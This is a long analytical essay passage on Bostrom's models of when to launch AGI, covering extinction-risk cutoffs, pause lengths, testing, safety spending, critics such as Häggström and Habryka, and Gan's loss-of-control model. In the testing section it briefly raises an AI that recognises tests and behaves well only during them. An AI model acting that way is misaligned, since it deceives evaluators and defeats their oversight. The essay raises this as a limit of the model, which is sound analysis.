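The recommended lengths also depend heavily on where Bostrom places the boundaries between stages. Across all eight scenarios, 32 of the 44 recommended pauses end exactly when one of his stages ends. If the windfall lasted three years instead of 1.3, many of the recommended pauses would probably last about three years. Nobody knows how long the windfall would last, so the model gives a good reason to pause while research is going unusually well, but it can't be used to predict how many months that will be.

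Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly towards AGI and be ready to slow down once they have it. To test the first half of this advice, he lets the decision-maker shorten the period before AGI as well as choose the pause after it. In many scenarios it is best to skip the period before AGI.

Suppose the risk is 50% today, AGI is 20 years away by default, and research removes 5% of the risk each year until then. If people can't speed up AGI, their best choice in the model is to pause for about 11 months when it arrives, which lowers the risk to around 10%. If they can have it immediately, their best choice in the model is to launch after 1.3 years, at a risk of 26%. They accept the extra risk because they would get longer and better lives almost 20 years sooner.

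This result again depends on the high death rate. In the model, 39% of the people now alive die within 20 years. With the rising death rate, about 24% would, which makes skipping those years less attractive. Bostrom also doubts that anyone could do much to change when AGI arrives, since that depends largely on technical difficulty and competition between developers. He thinks company leaders and governments may have more control over the pause.

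The death rate could change before the launch too. Weaker AI might help people make biological weapons or provoke a major war, and Bostrom thinks a sudden change is more likely to be for the worse. If the death rate doubled once AGI existed, the best pause for an 80% risk in the scenario above would fall from 6.3 years to 2.6. If medicine instead brought the death rate down to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause would be 18 years, because people would be less likely to die while waiting.

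### Testing before launch

In the models above, people know how dangerous the system is, but Bostrom also considers what happens if they don't. The system's initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut its risk by another 20%, and its chance of failing a test equals its risk at that point. After each result, the decision-maker revises the risk estimate and chooses whether to launch or keep working.

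In the scenario where AGI already exists, the first test comes after about ten weeks. By then safety work has lowered the average risk from 50% to 40%. Because safer systems are more likely to pass, a pass lowers the estimate to 24% and a failure raises it to 64%. One pass is therefore fairly weak evidence, and a launch looks reasonably safe only after several passes in a row.

Testing can delay the launch or bring it forward. In one scenario, it delays the average launch from 3.9 years to 5.05 and lowers the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it brings the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk slightly. People are still better off, because they stop waiting when a system keeps passing tests and spend longer on one that keeps failing.

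The gains are small, at most 3.6% of expected well-being. Bostrom attributes this partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive, and he notes that researchers could also learn from real tests what to fix. But his model could also overstate the gains, because it assumes that a more dangerous system is always more likely to fail. If a system recognised the tests and behaved well during them, people would learn very little from its passing. Bostrom acknowledges that testing is also useless if the people in charge intend to launch whatever the results are.

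### Pauses that go wrong

The models treat the launch date as something that one person can set with a knob. In reality different groups want different dates, and an attempt to delay AI might achieve something else. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm:

- A pause that comes too early could make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more.
- A ban could push the work into secret programmes or less cooperative countries.
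- An exemption for national security could move AI from companies to the military.
- Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances in a sudden and more dangerous jump when it ends.
- A temporary pause could turn into a permanent ban.

The last danger Bostrom describes is that the launch keeps being postponed. He compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps putting off the cold water. If the people who control the launch are always healthy and not very old, each new group may have its own reasons to wait a little longer.

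Another commenter objected that most of these describe a pause that fails, which doesn't show that a successful pause would be a mistake. That's fair, but someone deciding whether to support a pause has to consider how likely it is to fail, and the models don't include that probability.

Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but brings more risk of bureaucracy, militarisation and a permanent ban. An international ban could prevent work from moving elsewhere, but only with strict enforcement, which might become oppressive. He sees more promise in limited agreements, such as one in which the United States and China both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check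 that their biggest computing centres are idle.

Bostrom's preferred kind of pause may be too short to match the results of his own models. He puts the front-runner's current lead at a small number of months. That might cover the 3.6-month pause in the scenario with very rapid progress, but not the 1.3 years that is often optimal in his scenarios, let alone six years. Those longer pauses would need competitors or governments to cooperate, which brings back many of the dangers he lists.

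The same analysis applies to policies that slow AI as a side effect. Bostrom mentions restrictions on chip exports, taxes on data centres, and laws that make it harder to lay off workers. Jones's proposed tax on AI chips would be another example. A government might adopt any of these for other reasons, but it would still need to know whether slowing AI was harmful or beneficial.

Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Kulveit expected people to quote the surgery analogy and "swift to harbor" in favour of acceleration anyway, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

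## The case for giving weight to humanity's survival itself

Bostrom's conclusion that living people should often accept a high extinction risk surprised readers who knew his earlier work. Bostrom (2003) had argued that almost nothing matters as much as avoiding extinction. That argument relied on a total view, which adds up everyone's well-being and counts it equally whenever they live.

In the 2003 paper, Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by over 10 million years. He supposes that the galaxies around ours contain about 10 trillion stars and that each star could support 10 billion people. Each second of delay in settling them would then lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. That seems to favor speed, but galaxies last for billions of years, and a delay of 10 million years would use up only 1% of a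 billion-year future.

His definition of existential risk covers extinction and anything else that would permanently and drastically reduce what humanity could achieve. A permanent ban on advanced AI might do that, so his argument supports waiting for safer AI, perhaps for a very long time, but not giving AI up.

In the same paper, Bostrom considers someone who thinks our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist. If none of the six billion people then alive would live to see humanity settle the stars, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. Bostrom compares that loss to the harm from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but wouldn't always come first. But he thought it overconfident to put the chance that some of those people would survive that long below about 1%. If extra years don't lose value quickly,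 even that small chance is worth an enormous amount. Someone who reasons this way has to weigh the danger of dying of old age against the danger of dying in a catastrophe, and has a reason to want technology sooner.

This is the 2026 argument without the death rates and launch dates. The two papers are consistent because each one's conclusion depends on which people it counts.

### Häggström's criticism

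The mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his views about AI, objects to Bostrom's decision to work out the person-affecting view and leave the impersonal perspective for later. He calls the sentence that postpones it "a kind of deniability clause", because if people attack the recommendations, Bostrom can reply that he was only showing where the person-affecting view leads. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for both what they publish now and what they postpone, especially if a catastrophe could come before they finish the rest. Bostrom wrote on the forum that the impersonal analysis "might never get done".

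Häggström also complains that Bostrom measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. Bostrom does discuss people who care about each other. A grandfather might want AI later for his granddaughter's sake, while she might want it sooner for his, and Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. But they can do so only among people already alive. If the grandfather also cares about people born 200 years from now, they can't want an earlier launch for his sake. In a footnote, Bostrom accepts that people may care about possible future generations, but his models leave this out.

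Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) had already argued for democratic consent from voters who understand the risk, rather than unanimous consent, because no large project could go ahead if every person had a veto. In 2026 he suggested a solid majority of the world's population as a minimum. The objection is serious, but it doesn't settle whether future people count, because a majority of living people could refuse a gamble that would lengthen their lives or approve one that would horrify a longtermist.

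In the 2025 paper, Häggström called longtermism "an impractical detour" in arguments about AI risk. He saw no need to discuss people a million years from now when AI might kill everyone by 2030. Bostrom's paper shows why that detour may be necessary. If AI would add enough years to living people's lives, the danger to them is no longer a decisive reason for caution. Someone who still wants to reject a 20% risk has to dispute that AI would add that many years, or count something besides living people's years of life.

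### A certain disaster and an uncertain one

Bostrom's now-or-never model treats a 97% risk of extinction like the certain death of 97% of people, as one forum commenter noticed. The commenter argues that most people would refuse the certain disaster, even if the survivors got their 1,400 years. The gamble is worse in one respect, because it would probably leave nobody, while the certain disaster would leave about 240 million people who could have children and rebuild. The commenter concludes that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should refuse the gamble too. To make the certain disaster fairer, the commenter suggests choosing the survivors at random or in whole groups of families and friends.

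The objection also applies at lower risks. If the risk is 50% today and research cuts it by 5% a year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's timing model is after about nine years, when the risk is 32%. In the model, taking that risk is as bad as certainly killing nearly a third of the people then alive.

Bostrom's reply that a lottery might be wrong for other reasons answers part of this. People may refuse the certain deal because someone would have to kill the losers, or because the winners would live for centuries while the losers got nothing. Neither reason applies in the same way to a risk that everyone shares, so a person can consistently refuse the deal and accept the gamble.

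His reply doesn't work if nobody does the killing. Suppose one asteroid is certain to kill a random 97% of people and another has a 97% chance of killing everyone. The model treats them as equally bad. Many people would surely rather face the first, despite all the grief and inequality it would cause, because humanity would survive it. If so, they value humanity's survival in a way the model leaves out.

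*Against Person-Affecting Views* (2009) describes a case in which everyone alive becomes sterile. Nobody dies early, and most people are unhappy but carry on with their lives until humanity dies out. If only the well-being of living people counts, their unhappiness is the whole loss. The essay argues that this leaves out something important, and that what ultimately matters is the world as a whole, not only the particular people in it.

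### How much weight changes the answer

We can add the value of humanity's survival to Bostrom's model as a single number, F, measured in life-years for each person now alive. If AI succeeds, the total for each living person is 1,400 + F. If nobody ever launches AI, it is 40 + F. Launching is better when

(1 − p)(1,400 + F) > 40 + F

which gives the cutoff

p* = (1,400 − 40)/(1,400 + F)

The timing model similarly adds F times the chance that the launch succeeds. The table assumes that research removes 10% of the remaining danger each year. It also keeps Bostrom's constant death rate, which makes the shorter delays too short.

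| F, in life-years per living person | Cutoff, now or never | Best delay if the risk is 20% today | Risk at that launch | Best delay if the risk is 50% today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 8 months | 18.6% | 9.4 years |
| 1,400 | 49% | 7 years | 9.5% | 17 years |
| 14,000 | 9% | 28 years | 1.1% | 39 years |
| 140,000 | 1% | 56 years | 0.06% | 67 years |

These values of F are small by longtermist standards. If the population stayed at its present size and future people counted in full, each year of humanity's future would add about one life-year per living person. The bottom row would then correspond to 140,000 more years, less than half the time our species has existed. Someone who expected that future but gave each later person 1% of the weight of a living one would have an F of 1,400, enough to halve the cutoff.

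Much larger values are possible. Häggström cites Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future, more than a million for each person alive now. If they each lived for 73 years and counted in full, the cutoff would be about 1 in 67,000.

A person who doesn't want to estimate future populations could choose F by asking how many years of life she would give up for humanity to survive. A medicine might, for example, give everyone alive 1,400 good years but make humanity permanently sterile. If she would turn it down, she thinks 40 years with a human future are better than 1,400 without one, so her F is at least 1,360 and her cutoff is below 50%.

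A much smaller F makes little difference to the now-or-never choice. If humanity's survival is worth as much to her as all of her remaining 40 years, the cutoff falls only from 97% to 94%. So a preference for humanity's survival overturns Bostrom's result only if it is strong enough to compete with the extra centuries he assumes AI would bring.

Häggström also discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who gave 2% as the largest extinction risk he would accept from AI and called this his "Faust parameter". In the model above, a 2% cutoff implies an F of about 66,600. But Aaronson might also doubt that AI would give anyone 1,400 years, so we can't use his answer to measure how much he values humanity's survival. Häggström warns against applying a limit like this to each new AI system separately. Thirty-five releases with a 2% risk each would make extinction more likely than not.

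### AI could also protect the future

The cutoff calculation assumes that humanity's future is equally safe and equally good with or without AI. If humanity had a 3% chance of dying out from other causes, and successful AI would remove that danger, the cutoff would be at least 3%, however large F was. AI might also make the future better. If it made F ten times larger, the cutoff for someone who cared mostly about the future would be about 90%, close to the 91% that Jones found with a very low discount rate.

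So on a total view, even a very dangerous launch can be better than never having AI. Someone who holds that view can still reject a launch this year, because waiting gives up almost none of a very long future. The objection from humanity's survival is therefore strongest as an argument for delay.

Other dangers limit how long that delay should last. Suppose they have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and research cuts the remaining AI risk by 10% each year. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival should launch once the AI risk has fallen to about 0.9%, which takes 29 years if it starts at 20%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

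That post also warns that selfish actors should accept more risk than would be good for humanity, so sharing safety techniques might not always make extinction less likely. Suppose a technique cuts a system's risk from 40% to 15%. This helps if a company was going to launch the system anyway, but does harm if the company would otherwise have kept it switched off and now launches it because it considers 15% acceptable.

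### What a longer wait takes from the living

One commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's paper asked how long people would wait to launch the AI if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the extinction risk falls from 18.6% to about 6%. The wait grows by at least four years for every combination of starting risk and rate of progress in Bostrom's basic timing table.

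If people would give up half of their life expectancy, every launch would come at least 28 years later. If the risk today is 20% or less, they could still expect more than 550 years of life. The commenter admits that the sacrifice is pointless if research makes no progress, because the risk would be just as high after the wait.

People wouldn't share the 10% loss equally. In Bostrom's model, 24% of the people now alive would die during the 11 years and miss the longer life. With the more realistic rising death rate, about 11% would. Most of them would be old or ill, so the people with the least time left would lose the most from a longer wait for the sake of humanity's future.

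### Is it reasonable to count only the living?

Another commenter, Oliver Habryka, called the person-affecting stance in Bostrom's paper sociopathic. He compared it to the attitude of someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't mind killing others to avoid death. He added that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything on a slim chance of immortality.

The arithmetic supports Habryka's second point. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life, and otherwise either changes nothing or kills everyone. A generation that had 40 years left and only wanted to maximise its life expectancy should accept up to a 34% chance of extinction. If five generations in a row had each taken that risk, humanity would have had about a one-in-eight chance of surviving.

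His first point is less fair, because person-affecting views have serious defenders who aren't selfish. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, defends a version in which an act is permissible or impermissible only because of how it would affect particular people. He asks whether anyone could object to the act on grounds of their own self-interest. A drowning stranger could object if you failed to rescue them, but nobody could object that you failed to create them. Pummer lists Jonathan Glover, Derek Parfit, Bostrom and Nick Beckstead among the philosophers who disagree.

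*A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* explains why people feel torn about whether we have reason to create happy people. Future lives could contain everything that makes our lives valuable, including joy, knowledge, achievement and love. But if we decline to create a happy person, no existing person is worse off, so declining looks like "a victimless crime". Someone who finds this convincing can spend her life helping others and still see no reason to create more people.

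This defence answers the charge of selfishness, but it doesn't justify setting F to zero. Suppose a scientist has spent her career on a problem she hopes her successors will solve. Extinction would ruin that hope, and she already exists, so a person-affecting view that counts people's goals has to include the loss. In the forum discussion, Jan Kulveit similarly objected that Bostrom's calculation leaves out people's wish for the world not to end.

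Most person-affecting views also don't require us to ignore everyone born after today. In 2003, Bostrom included people who will come to exist. It is hard to say who they are, because even a short delay to AI would change when couples conceive, and so which children are born. A policy can therefore make the future worse without making any particular future person worse off, which philosophers call the non-identity problem. *Against Person-Affecting Views* treats this problem as a reason to reject such views, while Pummer thinks a version of them can survive it.

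### Giving several views some weight

Bostrom told critics on the forum that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, or one group in a "moral parliament". A moral parliament is a way of handling moral uncertainty in which each ethical view gets delegates in proportion to how likely you think it is to be right, and the delegates bargain over what to do.

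A simpler method is to average the views, weighted by confidence in each. Someone might be 99% confident that F is zero and 1% confident that it is 140,000. The average is 1,400, so the cutoff is 49%. With 10% confidence in the second view, the cutoff is 9%. If the second view counts all 10¹⁶ possible people in full, even one chance in a thousand that it is right lowers the cutoff to about 1.5%. The view with the largest numbers therefore almost entirely determines the cutoff. There is also no agreed way to check that the values under two views are in the same units.

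A parliament limits this problem, but it would probably still choose a longer delay than the one that is optimal in Bostrom's models. In the example with a 20% risk today, waiting 11 years instead of eight months reduces living people's life expectancy by a tenth and the extinction risk by about two-thirds. Delegates who cared mainly about humanity's survival would concede a lot on other issues to get that delay.

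Bostrom's reply is a good reason to study the person-affecting view separately. He also concedes the critics' main point, because a view that should get only part of the weight in a decision can't set the launch date by itself. Habryka complained that the paper often omits this limit on the view's weight, for example when it calls surgery the appropriate analogy for building superintelligence. Bostrom answered that the title already limits the paper to "existing people". Habryka replied that existing people care about the future too, so readers can't tell from the title that the models leave out that concern.

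### How governments treat the future

Bostrom also argued that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might exist in the distant future. Habryka answered that governments plan decades ahead in climate policy and centuries ahead in rules on nuclear waste. Bostrom replied that governments still come closer to benefiting their current citizens than to benefiting all possible future people equally. They spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on services for people alive now, and they often leave large debts to the next generation. Habryka accepted that governments don't care equally about future people, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone alive has a happy life.

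Habryka's distinction matters here. Government budgets are good evidence against an F in the millions, and Shulman and Thornley's argument about overshooting gives a reason not to impose one on voters, but neither shows that F is zero. Even if they did, they would only describe how governments behave, which may be short-sighted.

Ordinary discounting would greatly reduce the weight of future generations but not remove it. Suppose a government counted everyone born later as fully as people alive today, but discounted all life-years at 3% a year. If the population would otherwise stay constant, and the same number of people would be born each year with or without AI, the now-or-never cutoff would be about 30%, compared with 44% if the government counted only people now alive.

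## Why accepting a high risk and paying heavily to reduce it are compatible

The 44% cutoff for a government that counts only people now alive lies between the 25% that Jones's model gives for a halved death rate and Bostrom's 97%. All three numbers come from the short formula for trading lives against lives, which leaves out consumption and the quality of life. We can also write it as

p* = 1 − (ρ + m1)/(ρ + m0)

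The smallest chance of survival a person should accept equals the value of her life without AI divided by its value with AI.

Jones and Bostrom each write this differently. In Jones's formula for a singularity, the fraction is the first term, and a second term for consumption shrinks towards zero as γ rises, so his cutoffs for a halved death rate settle near 25%. Bostrom has a longer version in an appendix, which reduces to this one if safety research makes no progress and life is equally good before and after AI.

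### From 25% to 97%

We can get from Jones's cutoff to Bostrom's by changing one input at a time:

| Change | ρ | m0 | m1 | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's inputs | 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 25% |
| People have 40 years left instead of 100 | 1% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 57% |
| AI gives them 1,400 years instead of 200 | 1% | 2.5% | 0.07% | 69% |
| They have no impatience | 0% | 2.5% | 0.07% | 97% |

The largest step comes from how many years people have left, not from what AI can do. People with 40 years left have less to lose than people with 100. Raising the prize from 200 years to 1,400 adds only 12 points, because at a 1% discount rate the extra 1,200 years are worth about 27 undiscounted years.

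The size of each step depends on the order in which we make the changes. If we removed impatience first, the cutoff would rise from 25% to 50%. Averaged over all six possible orders, impatience accounts for about 29 points of the 72-point gap between Jones and Bostrom, and the two death rates account for 21 or 22 each.

None of these changes affects whom the calculation counts or how it adds up their lives. Someone who finds 25% reasonable and 97% monstrous may still have an ethical objection to Bostrom's calculation, but it has to apply to Jones's too. The gap between the two numbers comes from how long people have left, what medicine could do, and how much people care about their own distant years. The last of these is the closest to an ethical choice, and many of Bostrom's later models discount future years at 3% rather than zero, which gives the 44%.

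### Whether to deploy, how much to spend and how long to wait

A cutoff is the highest risk at which having AI is still better than never having it. A risk below the cutoff isn't necessarily acceptable, since it may be possible to reduce it. A patient who would accept a 30% chance of dying in an operation would still want the surgeon to wash her hands, because that lowers the risk.

Jones's cutoffs and Bostrom's 97% are about whether to deploy AI at all. How much to spend on making it safer and how long to wait are separate decisions. Jones calls the question in his spending paper "complementary" to the one in his earlier paper.

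A person's cutoff, 1 − U0/U1, rises with U1, the value of her life if AI succeeds. The value of reducing the risk also rises with U1, because removing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth 1% of U1 to her. The people who expect the most from AI should therefore accept the most risk to get it and also pay the most to reduce that risk.

In Jones's spending results, raising the value of a life after AI from $10 million to $15 million raises the best safety budget from 15.8% of GDP a year to 20.2%. If life without AI is worth $10 million, the same change also raises the highest acceptable risk from zero to 33%.

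Someone can also have reason to refuse AI and still pay heavily to make it safer. Suppose she thinks life after AI would be worth only $5 million. She should refuse AI at any level of risk, but if others are going to build it anyway, Jones's model implies that she should still want to spend 8.3% of GDP on safety.

### One planner who would do both

Growiec and Prettner put both questions to the same imaginary planner in the 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)*. They first ask how large a risk of immediate extinction the planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. Then they assume that nobody can halt AI, and ask what share of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk. AI brings wealth in their model but doesn't lengthen lives. With log utility and 3% discounting, they get these results:

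| Growth with AI | Largest acceptable risk | Consumption given up each year to remove a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.7% | 71% |
| 10% | 19.5% | 76% |
| 20% | 34.9% | 82% |
| 30% | 45.4% | 87.5% |
| 40% | 52.9% | 91% |

At 30% growth, the planner would readily accept a 10% risk if the alternative were no AI, and would also give up seven-eighths of consumption to avoid that risk. At 5% growth, the planner would reject that risk if the alternative were no AI, but would still give up 71% of consumption to avoid it if AI were coming regardless.

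These payments look impossible, but they are less drastic in an economy that grows so fast. If consumption grows by 30% a year, someone who gives up 87.5% of it is always about seven years behind where she would have been. (The first few years would still be grim.)

The planner cares about more than the people now alive, but the results can also be read as applying only to them. A 3% discount rate could be the sum of a living person's 0.5% impatience and 2.5% death rate, if AI leaves that death rate unchanged.

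Growiec and Prettner prefer a curvature of 1.5, and their main conclusion is much more cautious. At that curvature, the acceptable risk at 30% growth falls to 0.28%. (One passage prints this as 0.0028%, but the table and the summary of results both give 0.28%.) The same planner would accept a higher risk, about 1.2%, if everyone died 50 years after AI takes over.

The 0.28% figure shouldn't carry much weight for anyone who starts from what people pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner have to set a level of consumption at which life is worth nothing, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. They seem to have measured consumption in dollars and set that level at $1 a year. With a curvature of 1.5, people would then have 99.5% of the well-being that any amount of money could give them. A year of life would be worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared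 with six in Jones's model.

If we rescale their utility function to match Jones's figure of six, the cutoff rises from 0.28% to about 16%. The log-utility results change less. The acceptable risk at 30% growth rises from 45% to 59%, and the yearly payment to remove a 10% risk falls from 87.5% to 80% of consumption. So after rescaling, the log-utility planner still accepts a large risk and pays heavily to reduce it, but the other planner no longer refuses almost all risk.

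### Money and time

Bostrom's argument gives no reason to oppose a large safety budget. If a government takes a tenth of everyone's income for safety research, people have less to spend, but the budget doesn't postpone AI. The case for accepting risk and the case for reducing it can conflict when reducing risk requires a delay, because some people die while they wait.

Bostrom's appendix shows how to turn a cutoff into a rule about waiting. People should launch once the risk has fallen to

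p* × (ρ + m0)/(ρ + m0 + r)

where r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research achieves nothing, r is zero and the launch threshold is simply the cutoff. That is why Jones applies his cutoffs only once waiting no longer lowers the risk. If research works quickly, the threshold can be far below the cutoff.

For example, suppose research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The cutoffs of 25%, 57%, 69% and 97% then become launch thresholds of 4%, 14%, 17% and 19%. People with cutoffs of 69% and 97% disagree about whether accepting an 80% risk is better than never having AI, but they would launch at almost the same time. Much of the argument about how much risk is tolerable therefore makes little difference to when people should launch.

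If AI's benefits doubled, each percentage point of risk removed would be worth twice as much, which would justify spending more to reduce the risk. But the best length of delay might hardly change, as in Bostrom's timing model.

### One person facing a 10% risk

Suppose a woman can expect 40 more years of life under the more realistic death rate, which starts at 0.75% and rises each year. She values each year 3% less than the one before. Launching AI today carries a 10% extinction risk, and if it works she can expect to live another 1,400 years. For simplicity, the example assumes AI doesn't change her income or quality of life.

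Her life is worth 20.6 years at full weight without AI and 32.6 with it. That puts her cutoff at 37%, so taking the 10% risk is clearly better than never having AI.

She should also want to spend a lot on safety. If her life without AI is worth $10 million, her life with it is worth about $15.8 million, close to the $15 million case in Jones's spending model. Once we correct the model's units, his results for a 1% risk apply to a 10% risk. If the danger were ten years away, she and everyone else should give up about a fifth of their income each year until then. An average American would give up roughly $113,000 in total, and everyone's spending together would cut the risk from 10% to about 6.2%.

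Now suppose that AI is ready today and the only choice is how long to wait. The answer depends on how fast research makes it safer:

| Danger removed each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1 years | 9.0% |
| 10% | 4.1 years | 6.5% |
| 20% | 4.5 years | 3.7% |
| 50% | 3.1 years | 1.2% |

If research removed less than 3% of the danger a year, she should launch immediately. With Bostrom's constant death rate of 2.5%, she should launch immediately even if research removed 10% a year.

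Spending more on safety research shortens the best wait only when research is already fast. Speeding research up from 5% to 10% a year nearly doubles the best wait, because each year of waiting achieves more. A government that funds safety research well may therefore have a better reason to pause than one that doesn't.

The gain from choosing the right launch date is fairly small. If research removes 10% of the danger a year, waiting 4.1 years instead of launching now is worth less than six months of life at full weight. Doubling the speed of research would be worth another 0.7 years. The quality of the research should matter more to her than the exact launch date.

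The first year of waiting is as bad for her as an extra 0.3 percentage points of extinction risk, or a loss of about $48,000. If a year of research removes 10% of the danger, it cuts the risk by a full percentage point, so the wait is worthwhile. But on Jones's assumptions about effectiveness, spending $48,000 per person on safety would cut the risk by about 2.2 points. Spending is therefore more effective than waiting at first, though its advantage shrinks as the budget grows and the easier problems run out.

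Nobody has good evidence for either number. If Jones overestimates how much spending can reduce the risk, a pause could easily reduce it with less sacrifice. But people would lose more from a delay if AI made them much richer as well as longer-lived, since they would have to wait for both.

### Houlden's pauses

In Houlden's extension of Jones's simpler model, a pause deprives people of economic growth rather than years of life. This should make pausing look better than in Bostrom's models, but the six-month pauses Houlden modeled were usually slightly harmful.

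In one case, adding ordinary growth is enough to stop the planner from using AI at all. It makes much less difference if AI would raise growth to 30%.

Houlden then lets the planner choose the length of the pause while the yearly extinction risk falls by 10% or 20% a year. In his original results, pausing was worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and either the discount rate or the curvature in consumption was low. The best pauses included a five-year pause that cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6% and a 13-year pause that cut it to 0.27%. People then ran AI for much longer because it was safer.

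The error he reported in August 2025 affects these estimates. His code had found local optima instead of global ones, so it returned the best option among similar ones and missed a better option further away. This can easily happen when a program calculates how long to pause. If a six-month pause is slightly worse than none, the program may return zero even if a five-year pause would be better.

His six-month results are therefore weak evidence against longer pauses. Safety work may take several years to make AI safe enough for people to use it much more, and a short pause would end before most of that benefit arrived.

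Houlden also warns that a pause by itself is unlikely to make AI safer. People would have to invest in safety research at the same time, and he suggests that later models should include both the pause and the research.

### A model with both

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, comes closest to doing this. He models a leading AI company that divides its computing power between serving customers, building stronger AI and doing safety research. A regulator wants to cap the monthly chance of catastrophe. It also wants no stage of development delayed by more than 12 months, because a rival could catch up in about a year.

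The numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a group that makes forecasts and policy proposals about advanced AI. At full speed, the company needs 18 months to get from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. Over that period, there is a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control. This differs slightly from the extinction risk p, because people might survive a loss of control.

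In Gan's main policy, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development plan. Its computing power quadruples each year, so after a year's delay the plan takes an eighth of it instead of half. The company can use the rest for more safety research.

The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers get nothing for the first two years and lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If safety research is as productive as the forecasts imply, customers lose only 4.1% of that value in a version with 7.5 months of initial safety work.

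Gan reports the risk and the lost services separately and doesn't count the people who die of ordinary causes during the delay. An assessment that considers only people alive today would have to include those deaths. But if losing control meant extinction, the woman in the example should accept a year's delay even if it reduced the risk by far less than 67 points.

His model also shows why a pause might help less than expected. Some of the danger comes from building stronger systems, and a pause stops that. The rest comes from systems already in use and continues for as long as people use them. Slowing down without improving safety could therefore increase the total risk, because people would spend more months with dangerous systems. Research may also be more productive later, when systems are more advanced, but a late pause can't undo harm that has already happened.

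If the productivity of safety research is less than 57% of Gan's central figure, no policy can meet both the cap on risk and the 12-month limit on delay.

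## How people value large risks and very long lives

With 3% impatience and a death rate that rises as she ages, the woman who faced a 10% risk had a cutoff of 37%. Without the impatience, her cutoff would have been 97%. Nobody has measured how people value a life of 1,400 years, or what they would pay to avoid a 10% chance of dying at once. Economists have measured what people pay to avoid much smaller risks and how they compare lives of around ten years. Jones and Bostrom both extrapolate far beyond those measurements.

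### The price of a large risk

Researchers who estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) often ask people about risk reductions of around 1 in 10,000, as Shulman and Thornley note. If we scaled a VSL of $10 million linearly, removing a 50% risk of death would be worth $5 million. But an average American who consumes $40,000 a year and has 40 years left will consume only $1.6 million in the rest of her life, so she couldn't pay $5 million even if she gave up all of it.

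Sherwin Rosen's 1988 paper *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy* defines the value of life as the rate at which someone would trade money for a small increase in her chance of survival. That rate changes as she pays more and has less left to live on. Cardoso and Dahis, in *Calculating the economic value of non-marginal mortality risk reductions*, warn that analysts usually multiply the value of a statistical life by the expected number of deaths avoided, which works for small changes in risk but is inaccurate for large ones.

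We can use Jones's utility function to estimate the size of the error. Suppose γ is 2 and a woman faces an immediate risk of death, p. To remove it, she would give up at most this share of her consumption for the rest of her life:

6p/(1 + 6p)

For a tiny risk this is almost exactly 6p, the straight-line price. The last column below shows the permanent rise in consumption she would require to accept the risk if she didn't already face it.

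| Risk of death | Straight-line price, % of consumption | Most she would pay to remove it | Least she would take to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 30% | 23% | 46% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% | 200% |
| 50% | 300% | 75% | no amount is enough |

Assuming that willingness to pay rises in proportion to risk causes little error at 1%, so it isn't a serious problem for Shulman and Thornley's calculation or Jones's example of a 1% risk. It matters more if the AI researchers who put the risk at 5% or 10% are right. As a shortcut, Jones spread the value of avoiding a 1% risk over 20 years and got 5% of GDP a year. The same shortcut would give 50% for a 10% risk, much more than people would be willing to pay.

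Economists call the amount in the last column willingness to accept. A person's wealth limits what she can pay to avoid a risk but not what she can demand for taking one. In this example, she would want her consumption tripled before she accepted a 10% risk, and no amount of money would be enough for a risk above one in seven. Bostrom cites a 2007 paper by Robert Hall and Jones that describes a similar effect in whole societies. As people get richer, extra consumption loses value quickly but extra years of life don't, so they spend a larger share of their income on health. Similarly, when someone is paid to take a risk, each further payment buys less that she wants while her life becomes more valuable to her.

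Jones's spending model is about what people would give up to reduce a danger, while his deployment model is about what they would need in return for accepting one. At a 10% risk, the second amount is more than five times the first. Which amount to use depends partly on what we think people are entitled to. An AI company that needs people's agreement before exposing them to the risk has to offer them the larger amount, but people who have to buy their own protection are limited by what they can afford.

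The VSL doesn't determine how large this gap is, because it fixes only the price of a very small risk. The price of a larger risk also depends on γ. If γ were 1, she would accept a 10% risk for a 95% rise in consumption, and a 50% risk for 403 times her present consumption. If γ were 3, no amount would make her accept the 10% risk. All three versions are consistent with the same $10 million VSL.

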